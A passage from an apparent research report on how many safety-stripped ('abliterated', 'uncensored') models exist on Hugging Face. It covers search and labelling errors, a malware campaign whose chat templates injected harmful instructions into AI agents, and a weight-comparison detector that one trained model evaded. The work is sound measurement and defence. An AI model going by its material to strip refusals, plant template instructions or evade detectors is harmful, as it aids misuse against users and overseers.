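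The largest figure comes from an online catalogue run by a company in Tallinn, which says it updates the catalogue hourly. By September 2026 the company claimed to list more than 15,000 abliterated models from more than 3,600 authors. It refers readers to a wiki for its counting method. Its summary of the catalogue omits the search terms and the criteria for including a model, so nobody could repeat the count from the summary alone.

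In a May 2026 alert, the law firm Akerman repeated a claim by the creator of the tool Heretic that people had used it to make over 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads in total. If all of these models had the "abliterated" tag that Heretic adds automatically, they would have made up nearly 60% of NPR's 6,000. It is unclear whether the 3,500 include copies, and the creator has an interest in showing that the tool is popular.

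Download totals are easy to confuse with numbers of models. Alice, a security company whose chief executive NPR interviewed, wrote in April of "millions of open-source models recently downloaded" that would not refuse. The whole hub had about 2.9 million models at the end of May, so the phrase only makes sense as a number of downloads. Download totals also depend heavily on who decides what is uncensored. Lin and colleagues counted Mistral-7B-v0.1 as uncensored, although it is a base model that nobody had stripped. It had over 19 million downloads, more than the creator of Heretic claimed for all the tool's models combined.

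### One set of models, several totals

Four models from earlier in the history of these labels show how much the choice of search matters. failspy's Llama model has "abliterated" in its name and no tags. askalgore's has "heretic" in its name, and its tags include "heretic", "uncensored" and "abliterated". Hartford's WizardLM model and QuantFactory's compressed copy of it both have "uncensored" in their names and tags. Searching these four for the three words in Stokel-Walker's article gives the following totals:

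| Search | Total |
|---|---|
| "Abliterated" in the name | 1 |
| "Abliterated" as a tag | 1 |
| Any of the three words in the name | 4 |
| Any of the three words in the name, without copies | 3 |
| Any of the three tags | 3 |
| All three tags at once | 1 |
| Totals for the three tags, added together | 5 |

The name search for "abliterated" finds only failspy's model and the tag filter for the same word finds only askalgore's, so two counts can be equal without having any model in common.

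The July figure may be so low because it counts models with all three popular tags rather than any of them. A search for any of the three should return far more models than a search for "abliterated" alone, yet 6,500 is only slightly above the 6,000 that NPR had reported for that one word. Hugging Face's filter requires every selected tag to match, so someone who selected all three would have found mainly Heretic models and their copies, and could then have written "or" instead of "and" when describing the result. This is a guess, and the figure could equally be a rounded total for one tag.

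Filtering by model type can also remove relevant results. In June 2026, Hugging Face's general list of models included three with "uncensored" in their names. The hub classified two as "Image-Text-to-Text" and one as "Any-to-Any", categories for models that handle images as well as text. A search limited to text generation would have excluded all three, although they can all write text. Two of the names also included a second label, "heretic" in one and "abliterated" in the other.

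### The gap between 6,500 and 15,000

The catalogue's definition probably explains much of the gap. NPR and NCITE treat abliteration as one of several ways to remove refusals. The catalogue uses "abliterated" for any model whose refusals were removed, whether by editing the weights directly, fine-tuning or other means, and it also includes repackaged versions. Many of these models would be labelled only "uncensored", so a search for "abliterated" would not return them.

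All the totals probably include copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals up to early March, when people were adding about 365 a month. At that rate, there would have been about 4,600 originals under all labels by the end of May. NPR's total of 6,000 is higher even though it covers only abliterated models, so it must include copies unless 10a Labs missed a large share of the originals.

Some of the difference comes from the dates. At 2.4 copies for each original, 365 originals a month means about 1,240 new repositories. Two months of growth, from July to September, would add about 2,500, less than a third of the 8,500 gap.

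If 10a Labs' total kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 19,800 repositories by September. This rough projection suggests that the catalogue's 15,000 isn't implausibly high. The press figures look too low to be totals for all safety-stripped models. They make more sense as the results of a search for one label or one combination of tags.

Deleted pages could widen the gap further. A search of the hub returns only pages that exist that day, while the catalogue also records disappearances. It is unclear from the catalogue's summary whether the 15,000 still includes models that have disappeared. If the catalogue had recorded all 936 copies from the Triangle104 account and kept them in its count after the account disappeared, they would make up about 11% of the gap.

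The catalogue stores hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the contents of files. Identical files have identical hashes, so the operator could remove exact re-uploads, which a simple search can't do, and report how many distinct sets of files remain. This method would not match compressed copies to their originals.

The catalogue also reports more than 1,000 terabytes of weight files, or about 67 gigabytes per model. An uncompressed model with 8 billion parameters, the most common size in Sokhansanj's data, takes about 16 gigabytes. Many of the catalogue's entries must therefore be much larger or contain several versions of one model. A count of files would be even higher than 15,000.

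### What the tenfold rise supports

NPR's comparison starts in the year failspy introduced the word "abliterated". The total was therefore close to zero until May 2024, and the 600 came from at most eight months of uploads. NCITE's comparison with 2023 starts from zero, so it can't give a growth rate. It could also mislead readers into thinking nobody had stripped a model by then, although Hartford published the "uncensored" WizardLM model in May 2023.

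A running total rises even when the upload rate is constant. If the 600 models had accumulated by the end of 2024, uploaders had added about 75 a month. At that rate, the total would have reached about 1,900 by the end of May 2026, roughly three times as many. To reach 6,000, uploaders had to add about 318 a month, so the tenfold rise in the total corresponds to a roughly fourfold rise in the monthly rate.

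Even the fourfold rise depends on when in 2024 the total was 600, which NPR doesn't specify. If the total was 600 at the end of August, uploaders added about 150 a month until then and about 257 a month afterwards, an increase of only 70%.

Heretic's automatic tags could also exaggerate the growth if the numbers come from a tag filter. Suppose half of all abliterated models had the tag in 2024 and 95% had it in 2026. The true totals would then be 1,200 and about 6,300, a fivefold rise.

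NPR's baseline of about 600 models also fits poorly with a later count. Lin and colleagues attributed only 548 models to abliteration up to July 2025, at least six months after the baseline. They classified most compressed models separately, so NPR's total may include compressed copies that they put in another category. Their search terms may also have missed many abliterated models.

10a Labs' monthly count of originals also rose, so there is still good reason to believe that people strip models more often than in 2024. NPR's figures are consistent with that increase but add little evidence for it, because they mainly show that many more pages now carry the word "abliterated".

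NCITE's finding that abliteration has overtaken other methods is plausible for 2026. Retrained models still outnumbered abliterated ones in Lin and colleagues' data, but those data end before Heretic appeared. Comparing labels would favour abliteration, because the label "abliterated" identifies the method and "uncensored" does not. Models made with Heretic also have both tags, so the result depends on which category a researcher puts them in.

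### How lawmakers and researchers use the counts

Members of Congress who tried the models in April argued mainly from what they had seen. In *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, Nickel (2026) reported for Politico that Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, was struck by how easy most of the tools were to get. Ogles said this made it more likely that the wrong person would obtain one. Nickel gives no count of models, and Ogles's argument holds without one, since a single capable model that anyone can download would be enough to create this risk.

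The September article from NCITE gives a count of more than 5,000 models and describes abliterated models as having no guardrails. The label doesn't guarantee that a model will answer every request, though readers could take the article to mean that all of them will. Stokel-Walker mentions an abliterated model that still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests according to its creator, who has little reason to overstate the refusals.

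Stokel-Walker uses the 6,500 figure to question how Hugging Face applies its content policy, which prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. He also notes that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes. The figure is therefore closer to a count of pages moderators might want to check than to a count of violations.

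Tech Against Terrorism, which tests how readily AI models assist terrorists, asks governments to treat the circulation of abliterated models as a major national-security concern and track their distribution. A running catalogue suits this better than an occasional search, because it can record when each model appeared and disappeared. It would also have to cover more than one hub. Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on at least one other hub, and NPR reports that Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is working to keep the tool available if sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models. After such a removal, the count on Hugging Face could fall sharply while people kept making the models and sharing them elsewhere.

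## Labelled models that were never stripped

A model's page can carry a label even though nobody removed the model's refusals. GPT-5 rejected 30% of 10a Labs' candidates as false matches, but whether other cases count depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Role-play models are the largest group of these cases and the hardest to classify.

### Role-play models

"Roleplay" and "role-play" are among the 18 terms in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Both words describe using a model to play a character in a conversation or story. A model card that lists role-play among an ordinary chatbot's abilities would also match.

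Lin and colleagues provide the only large count. They sorted 61 of the tags that uploaders use into ten groups by function and searched each model's metadata for them. Of their 11,598 uncensored models, 3,446 (30%) were labelled for sexual role-play. Only "general uncensored content" was more common, with 5,056. If that group covers tags such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", as its name suggests, about 6,200 models were labelled only with uses such as role-play, storytelling or coding. A manual check of 100 models found the assigned functions correct for 93, but it didn't test whether those models refused harmful requests.

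The "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag doesn't solve the problem, because it concerns a model's audience, not whether the model refuses requests. Even if all 1,916 models with the tag (16.52% of the total) were sexual role-play models, 1,530 of the 3,446 such models (44%) would lack it.

#### How often they refuse

None of the three large studies reports a refusal rate for role-play models as a group. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

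Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, and 37, not necessarily the same ones, also let users choose a censored or closed model such as GPT-4o. At least 22 must have done both, so most of the sexual role-play applications also offered a model with safeguards. Their operators may have intended that model for milder conversations, but a model's use for role-play is weak evidence that it has lost its refusals.

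In the team's behavioural test, the 84 uncensored models answered only 39.76% of prompts for adult content without a typical refusal phrase, the lowest figure for any of the 11 categories of harm. This is surprising because sexual uses are so common among these models. But many of the apparent refusals were probably answers with a disclaimer, as elsewhere in the test, since GPT-4o gave these responses an average harmfulness of 3.79 out of 5.

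Training data are another clue. Among the models that listed their datasets, the team classified 454 as trained on toxic data and 183 as trained on data with the refusals removed. Some of the toxic datasets came from role-play forums and character chatbots. Training on explicit conversations teaches a model to write them, but such data can still contain many refusals, as the team found when it checked two toxic datasets.

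The team could get a first estimate from the behavioural test if it separated the results by function. If sexual role-play models were as common in the sample as in the full count, they would make up about 14 of the 48 randomly chosen models. That is too few for a precise rate, but enough to show whether nearly all of them comply or many still refuse.

A larger test could not rely only on a list of refusal phrases, because a role-play model might decline by having its character change the subject. A model might also refuse a harmful request when asked directly but give the same instructions as part of a scene. Researchers would therefore have to send each request both directly and within a story, and compare the answers with those of the original model from which each was made.

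#### Whether to count them

The reason to include role-play models is that some have lost their refusals even though their makers mention only the intended use. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a developer merged the Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, with a model made for lewd writing. A search only for words such as "uncensored" could miss this merge. Qi and colleagues found in a 2023 paper, which 10a Labs cites, that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

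Accidental damage to safeguards is different from deliberate stripping, and many role-play models never had safeguards to remove. Pygmalion-6b, with over three million downloads, is on Lin's list of the ten most downloaded uncensored models. Its developers made it by training GPT-J for dialogue, and GPT-J had never been trained to refuse requests. A search for role-play finds both Pygmalion and the Llama 2 merge, but only the merge started from a model with safeguards.

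The choice could change Lin's total substantially. At most 2,915 of their models had more than one function, so at least 531 of the 3,446 sexual role-play models had no other function. Removing models with no other declared function would therefore lower the total by 531 to 3,446, leaving between 8,152 and 11,067. The true reduction is probably well below the maximum, because sexual role-play often overlaps with storytelling and other sexual content.

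The word "roleplay" alone is too weak as evidence that someone deliberately stripped a model. Counting models labelled with it would also distort trends, since the total would rise whenever character chatbots became more popular. Including these models makes more sense in a count of models that might answer harmful requests, but that count should report them separately until somebody has tested a random sample.

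### Base models

A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the further training that turns it into a chatbot, including any training to refuse. Lin and colleagues count the base models Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J as uncensored, but neither is safety-stripped, because neither had been trained to refuse in the first place.

These models are a small part of the count but a large part of its downloads. The 11,598 models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular accounted for nearly half:

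| Models in Lin and colleagues' count | Number | Downloads | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models: Mistral-7B-v0.1, GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models | 5 | 50.1 million | 27.9% |
| Mistral's own instruction-tuned models | 2 | 22.6 million | 12.6% |
| Pygmalion-6b | 1 | 3.0 million | 1.7% |
| Others in the top ten | 2 | 9.4 million | 5.3% |
| All remaining models | 11,588 | 94.3 million | 52.6% |

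At least eight of the ten most downloaded models were never stripped. Mistral itself released the two instruction-tuned models, so if they refuse little, that reflects the developer's choices. Without the top ten, the average falls from 15,461 downloads to about 8,100. Downloads cited as evidence of demand for stripped models therefore largely reflect demand for ordinary ones.

The effect on the number of models is smaller. At least 88% of the models matched a search term, so base models and their copies that matched none can make up at most 12% of the total. Other base models and copies could have matched because of a warning on their model cards.

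Including base models makes sense if the question is what criminals can use, because a buyer who wants help with a scam doesn't care whether the model lost its refusals or never had any. According to Lin and colleagues, sellers on underground forums advertised services such as WormGPT as running on the base model GPT-J. A count of how often people remove safeguards should leave base models out.

### Models freed of political censorship

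In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions affected by Chinese political censorship. The model had 2,167 likes in Lin and colleagues' data, more than any other on their list except Mistral-7B-v0.1. Perplexity changed the weights to remove a trained restriction, so r1-1776 resembles a safety-stripped model more closely than GPT-J does. But Perplexity wanted the model to answer political questions, not to help with weapons or fraud. A classifier that reads model cards could easily mistake r1-1776 for a safety-stripped model, because developers of both kinds write about removing censorship.

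The same ambiguity affects newer models. In July 2026 Multiverse Computing (2026) announced "uncensored versions" of two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B. The company says it removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics from the weights, and recommends the models for journalism and policy research. It also promises full answers "on any topic", which a reader could take to include harmful ones. It is unclear from the label and the announcement whether these models still refuse to write malware.

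10a Labs found that derivatives of Chinese models rose from 1% of new uncensored models in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Most of these derivatives may well be stripped, but researchers now have more reason to check what kind of restriction an uploader meant by "uncensored".

Political prompts cause the same problem in behavioural tests. At least six of the 49 prompts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* are political, so if a model refused them before retraining and answered them afterwards, the share of prompts it answered would rise by at least 12 percentage points. Testing r1-1776 and R1 on harmful requests alone would avoid this, and would show whether the political retraining had accidentally weakened other refusals.

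### Safety tools, datasets and warnings

People who build safeguards use many of the same words as people who remove them. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that other developers can use to block harmful messages. It reads a conversation and writes "safe" or "unsafe". A search of model cards for "unsafe" would find it, and Sokhansanj's filter for text-generating models would keep it because its output is text. A filter that removes only models declared as classifiers would therefore leave some safety tools in the count.

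Dataset names can be just as misleading. Developers need harmful requests both to teach a model to answer them and to check that it refuses, and the word "toxic" in a dataset's name doesn't show which use a developer made of it. Lin and colleagues describe ToxicQA as a benchmark for evaluating alignment and used 192 of its prompts to test an application. They also name toxicqa-Llama2-13B as a prominent uncensored model, and its name suggests that its maker trained it on the same kind of material.

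There is some evidence that keyword searches make fewer mistakes with datasets than with models. Lin and colleagues tested their search terms on 171 labelled datasets, of which 82 were censored, 50 toxic and 39 de-aligned (with refusals removed). They report an accuracy of 69.01%, a precision of 45.00% and a recall of 58.63%. These scores are low partly because the search could only label a dataset censored or uncensored, while the scoring used all three classes.

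If the team scored every match as "toxic", one set of counts reproduces all three percentages, with the terms matching 41 toxic datasets, 30 de-aligned ones and 5 censored ones. On those counts, the terms found 71 of the 89 uncensored datasets (80%) and wrongly flagged only 5 of the 82 censored ones (6%). A similar calculation for models suggested that the terms wrongly flagged about half of the censored models.

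Stock warnings on official model cards are a likely reason for the difference. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), safety sections often give general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without describing how the developer tested the model. The paper also found that safety vocabulary depends more on who developed a model than on its popularity or technical features. Cybersecurity terms appeared on 288 model cards, and terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appeared on 256. A search for dangerous subjects would therefore return many models from developers who write at length about risk.

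False matches therefore come in groups. If a developer puts the same warning on every card in a model family, a search term that matches the warning returns the whole family, along with any derivatives whose uploaders copied the card. UFinder made similar mistakes even though it used lineage as well as text. Lin and colleagues report that many models it wrongly classified as uncensored had disclaimers about unpredictable output.

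### Labels that promise too much

Some uploaders claim that a model is uncensored when it still refuses many requests. The modified models tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* complied with 80.0% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so a model one standard deviation below the average would still refuse about 31%. Compliance also depends on the subject. Lin and colleagues' uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware without a refusal phrase, but only 53% of those about hate and violence. A cut-off of 60% would make the same group of models look uncensored on malware but censored on hate and violence.

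The label is false if the derivative refuses harmful requests as often as the original. A derivative that still refuses some of them can be correctly labelled. If the original refused 95% of harmful requests and the derivative refuses 31%, somebody has weakened its safeguards, and it belongs in a count of safety-stripped models. Researchers can find the simplest false labels without sending any prompts, by comparing the files' hashes with those of the official release. A match means the uploader changed only the name or the card, though a compressed copy of the original would not match.

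#### Malware under an attractive name

Attackers have used the labels to lure people into downloading malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), an article on the security site Malspark, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts. They had 2,428 downloads by the following day, though fewer people may have been affected because one person can download a file more than once.

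One of the five models had "abliterated" in its name and the other four had "uncensored", so a name search for these two words would have counted them all. The "abliterated" model's name also began with the name of the popular producer whose 192 originals 10a Labs counted. That model received 1,488 of the downloads, or 61%, perhaps because people thought that producer had made it.

The first account had hidden a Windows program, which could control a victim's computer, at the end of two model files. Software for running models ignores that part of the file, so the models still worked. Four days after creating the repositories, the attacker changed the models' chat templates, the small scripts that prepare each conversation for the model. The new templates contained instructions for the models to show users a command that would start the hidden program. The second account used its templates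 to give harmful instructions to AI agents that could run commands.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the second account's three models were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, although one name referred to Qwen3.8. A count by name would record three uncensored models from two generations of Qwen instead of one small model. The first account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected developers to release. If it had labelled those "uncensored" too, a name search would have counted 12 models that didn't exist.

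A model that contains hidden malware may still have had its safeguards removed. An attacker could add the malware to a copy of an abliterated model, or to an ordinary model relabelled as abliterated. Only the ordinary model would be wrongly counted as stripped. To tell which had happened, someone would have to compare the weights with those of known models or test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

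Five repositories make almost no difference to a count of 12,360. But the scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data, not false labels, so it gives no estimate of how many harmless uploads have misleading names. The repositories also disappeared quickly from the hub. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five disabled by 29 November, although one of the files was still available from Ollama, another model library, where it had 173 downloads.

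### What it costs to remove the false matches

The easiest improvement is to count some terms only in certain contexts, as 10a Labs did with 12 of its search terms. A researcher could do the same with "roleplay", counting a model only if its page also describes weakened refusals. This would exclude ordinary character chatbots, but it would also miss stripped ones whose makers describe only the characters.

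A stricter rule would count a model only if its uploader names the method used. This would exclude the roughly 730 originals for which 10a Labs found no stated technique. If half of these are stripped and all the other originals are correctly classified, the rule would miss about 365 of 3,106 stripped originals, and recall among the models already found would fall to 88%.

Exclusion terms can remove safety tools from the results, but they can also remove stripped models. A rule that drops every page containing "guard" would remove Llama Guard, but also any stripped model described as having "no guardrails". Matching whole words would prevent that error. Excluding every card with a warning about harmful output would be worse, because people who strip models also write such warnings or keep the original developer's. It is safer to delete known stock sentences from the text before searching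 it. A model with both a stock warning and the word "abliterated" would then stay in the results.

Base models are easier to exclude. Filtering out a list of official releases would remove them with almost no loss of recall, provided that the list identifies exact repositories instead of matching parts of names. Excluding every model without a declared parent would wrongly remove stripped models too, since many of their uploaders leave that field empty.

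Human checks of a random sample don't have to reduce recall at all, because researchers can use them to correct the total without discarding any group. Suppose a search returns 5,000 models with strong labels and 3,000 with only loose ones such as "roleplay". Reviewers check 200 from each group and find that 95% of the first sample and 20% of the second are stripped. The estimate is:

5,000 × 0.95 + 3,000 × 0.20 = 5,350

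The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 225 models. Counting all 8,000 matches would include 2,650 false ones, while dropping the loose group would lose 600 stripped models, or 11% of those the search had found. Sampling each group separately avoids both errors and requires 400 checks.

Those checks can be quick for a safety tool or an official base model. But if a role-play model's card doesn't mention refusals, reviewers can't tell by reading whether the model was stripped. They would have to run it and its original on the same prompts. At Lin and colleagues' minimum of ten minutes per installation, installing 200 such models and their originals would take about 67 hours, or less if some shared an original.

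## Stripped models that carry no label

Searches for labels also miss stripped models. Lin and colleagues inferred from lineage that two models without an explicit label were probably uncensored. The web applications in their study used a third such model, MythoMax-L2-13b, more than any other uncensored model.

### Three models without an explicit label

The model card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, joey00072's *ToxicHermes*, describes the model as an existing chatbot, OpenHermes 2.5, plus a dataset called toxic-dpo, and doesn't mention refusals. Lin and colleagues suspected the model was uncensored because the dataset was harmful, and sent it 55 harmful prompts. It answered 51 of them (92.73%) without a typical refusal phrase, compared with an average of 69.29% for all the uncensored models they tested.

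A search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would miss ToxicHermes, but a broader list of terms might find it. Its name includes "Toxic", and its dataset comes from an account called "unalignment", which matches Sokhansanj's term "unalign\*". Its "rlhf" and "dpo" tags could mislead a classifier. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer some answers to others, so developers can use it to teach refusals or to remove them. Lin's team accepted both RLHF and DPO as signs of safety training when choosing its censored models.

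The high response rate doesn't prove that joey00072 removed any safeguards. Lin's team describes OpenHermes as already uncensored but doesn't report its response rate. If OpenHermes also answered about 90% of the prompts, the extra training changed little.

Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 fits the definition of a safety-stripped model less well. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that had never been trained to refuse requests, on three datasets whose makers had deliberately removed refusals and similar content. The developers avoided adding safeguards, but the base model had none to remove. Lin's team calls the model "likely" uncensored and gives no test result for it.

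One of the three datasets, Capybara, appears in the metadata of 87 models that the team classified as uncensored, more than any other dataset. Training on Capybara leaves a base model without refusals but might weaken the refusals a chatbot already has, so someone counting stripped models would have to check which kind of model each developer started with.

MythoMax matters more for estimates of use. It was an option in 18 of the 52 uncensored web applications that Lin's team examined, compared with 10 for the next most common uncensored model. Its name is a brand, and the tags on its hub page, Gryphe's *MythoMax-L2-13b* (2023), cover only technical matters such as the task, language, software and architecture.

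MythoMax is a merge, but Gryphe names its parents, MythoLogic-L2 and Huginn, only in the text of the card. The metadata lists a licence and a language but no base model, so a program that reads the base-model field would find no parents. Gryphe uploaded the model in August 2023 and still left the field empty when updating the card after the release of Llama 3.

MythoMax's card recommends it for "roleplaying and storywriting", so a card search for "roleplay" would find it. Dropping that term would remove many ordinary character chatbots from a count, but it would also remove the model that these applications used most. It is unclear whether MythoMax is safety-stripped. Lin's team classified it as uncensored, but the card doesn't show whether any of its ancestors had refusal training. A researcher would have to trace both parents back to their original models to find out.

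### Why uploaders leave labels off

Many uploaders document very little about their models, and the removal of refusals is only one of the things they leave out. Ajibode and colleagues found no variant type in the name, tags or configuration of 70.72% of releases.

Many models have no card at all. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share at over 60%, but Laufer and colleagues and González and colleagues both found about a third in datasets of more than 1.5 million models. The lower figure is better supported, because the higher one may come from a smaller study of 63,000 models. González's team cites that study, and its figures for licences and accuracy match those in the atlas paper.

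Many existing model cards are also incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) took a snapshot of 2,942,466 models and examined documentation for those with signs of reuse. On average, it found only 19.51% of the model-card information it looked for.

A well-known brand can also make a label unnecessary. 10a Labs found the Dolphin family of models in 499 (30%) of 1,643 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. Venice.ai commissioned one Dolphin model whose name includes both brands but no word indicating that safeguards are missing. Other accounts made 73 copies of it. If the copies kept the name, a name search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would miss the original and all 73 copies.

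People who merge models often invent a new name for the result. Lin's team gives the example of Cognitron-8B, which somebody made by combining two uncensored models with a reasoning model. Someone who makes such a merge may not think of it as removing safeguards, because other people have already removed them from the parent models.

Renaming can also hide where a model came from. The sexual role-play service Muah.AI offered users two compressed Dolphin models as "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin's team identified the original models from user discussions, and believes the operators wanted to conceal them. Muah.AI did this inside an application, but an uploader could do the same on a model hub.

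### Removals for a stated purpose

Some uploaders may avoid labels to keep their models online. The model that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026 was a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and its name described it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker reported the removal in Transformer on 11 November, the same creator still had another GLM-5.3 model on the hub, with the same name except for those three words. An "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 was also still available.

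Judging by the two GLM-5.3 models' names, Hugging Face seems to have removed one and kept the other because of their stated purposes, which would fit its content policy. But it didn't explain the decision, and it left up another developer's GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". According to Lin's team, Hugging Face intervenes only after users report a model, so it may have removed this one because somebody reported it.

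If uploaders conclude that the stated purpose led to the removal, they have a reason to stop advertising attacks. They have much less reason to drop "abliterated", since models with that word stayed up and it helps people find them. A model whose uploader dropped the mention of attacks but kept "abliterated" would still appear in a count by label. The count would miss more models if moderators began to act on "abliterated" itself, or if uploaders expected them to.

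One removal is too little evidence to show that uploaders are becoming more secretive. Researchers could use dated lists of repositories to check whether uploaders who had a model taken down later removed labels from their other models more often than similar uploaders who had none taken down.

### Following lineage and known accounts

The easiest way to look for unlabelled models is to start with known uncensored models and datasets and list every model that declares one of them as a source. UFinder used such links to infer a model's status from related models, but only among models its team had already collected. The team also identified 559 uncensored datasets. Searching the whole hub for models that declare any of these datasets would take at least 559 tag queries, and more if the lists of results are long. The search would find ToxicHermes if toxic-dpo is among the 559, but would miss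 MythoMax, which declares no datasets.

Few models have the necessary metadata. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face had a declared base model and 7.1% had a declared dataset. Some of the others are original models, so the share of derivatives with a declared base model must be higher. Missing datasets are a bigger problem because nearly every model has training data.

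*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) asked people who publish models and people who use them what makes a model's lineage hard to trace. Undocumented base models were the most common answer in both groups, at 40.0% among publishers and 45.3% among users. Inconsistent names accounted for 26.0% and 23.2%, respectively. Both groups verified a model's base mainly from metadata and reputation, so a false declaration could go unnoticed for a long time.

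Crawling every repository from known accounts doesn't depend on labels or declared parents, but the researcher needs a list of accounts. 10a Labs crawled 15 prolific ones. It also found that 61% of producers had published just one uncensored model. Another 10a Labs finding was that 22 accounts had made 31% of the originals, so crawling only those accounts would miss the other 69% of originals already found. If researchers choose accounts because of their labelled models, they will also miss every account that doesn't use labels.

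Crawls of large repackagers return mostly irrelevant models. One student developer had published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as uncensored copies.

### Comparing a model with its original

When an uploader declares no parent, a researcher can try to identify it from the model's behaviour. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, they identified derivatives with a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to MythoMax, which has 13 billion. The test can show that one model comes from another, but not whether anyone removed its refusals.

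Tests of this kind often rely on metadata that unlabelled models lack. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to identify a model's ancestors in a pool, such as a parent and grandparent among eight unrelated models. It takes the correct answers from the base-model field and excludes models where that field is empty. Its results may not hold for models whose uploaders hide or misstate the parent.

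Once the original is known, comparing the two models' internals can reveal an edit. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines two measurements. One uses the numbers that a model computes while it reads a prompt. In a model that refuses, these differ between harmful and harmless prompts along a direction associated with refusal. Hurtado divides the size of this gap in the suspect model by its size in the original:

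ρ = gap in suspect model / gap in original

The ratio is near 1 if refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear.

The other measurement subtracts one model's weights from the other's and asks how far a single pattern accounts for the difference. For each table of weights it uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the sizes of the separate patterns that make up the difference, largest first:

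E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, E₁ is 9/11, or 0.82. Hurtado averages E₁ over the tables in the model's middle layers. Abliteration usually gives a high value, but so do some harmless edits. The detector therefore puts both measurements on a common scale and adds them, so that a low ρ or a high E₁ raises the score.

Hurtado tested the detector on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless derivatives. A randomly chosen uncensored model had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With a cut-off chosen on the same data, the detector missed 4 of the 57. With cut-offs chosen on other model families, it caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

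Those error rates are low enough for choosing models to inspect, but too high for counting stripped models when they are rare. If 100 of 10,000 unlabelled derivatives were stripped, a detector with those rates would flag 90 of them along with 1,089 harmless models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be stripped. The 11% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from just 37 models.

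The detector needs a trustworthy original for comparison. When Hurtado gave it an already abliterated model as the supposed original, it missed both of the models tested, because the same refusals had been removed from the suspect and the reference. An honest mistake, such as comparing a stripped chatbot with its developer's base model instead of the chatbot it came from, mattered less. It lowered E₁ from 1.0 to 0.77, but the detector still caught the edit. Researchers should therefore get the reference from the developer's official release rather than rely on the one the uploader names.

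Computing power is another limit. Each comparison requires the full weights, and Hurtado's tests also required running the model. Hurtado had one 64-gigabyte workstation and fully processed only 71 of the 273 models collected for the study. A determined uploader could also train a model to evade the detector. Hurtado did this with one small Qwen model, which passed as harmless while giving unsafe responses to all 20 test prompts.

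### Testing refusals directly

Harmful test prompts can identify a stripped model even when nothing in its name, card or declared parent indicates that it is stripped. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of public derivatives. The researchers started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and narrowed these to about 1,300 by keyword. A language model then scored the documentation, and the researchers chose a varied group by hand. The main test covered 14 models, including the originals, and used 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks.

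The table compares seven derivatives with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using an average score from five sets of prompts about harmful requests and attacks. A positive number means that the derivative was less safe:

| Derivative | Fall in safety score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.16 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.65 |
| code-instruct | 3.05 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 1.98 |
| Abliterated | 1.92 |
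| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.09 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.19 |

The model labelled "Abliterated" lost less safety than one made for programming and one made for function calling, which lets a model operate other software. It even accepted slightly fewer harmless requests than the original. A count of every derivative that lost more than two points would include the programming and function-calling models but not the abliterated one.

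Abliteration had a much clearer effect in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), which sent six sensitive prompts to two larger models and their abliterated versions. The originals refused all or nearly all of the prompts, while the abliterated versions each refused at most one.

Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Because their sample wasn't random, their results can't show what share of unlabelled derivatives are stripped. None of the three large counts included tests on a random sample of unlabelled derivatives either.

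#### Accidental loss of refusals

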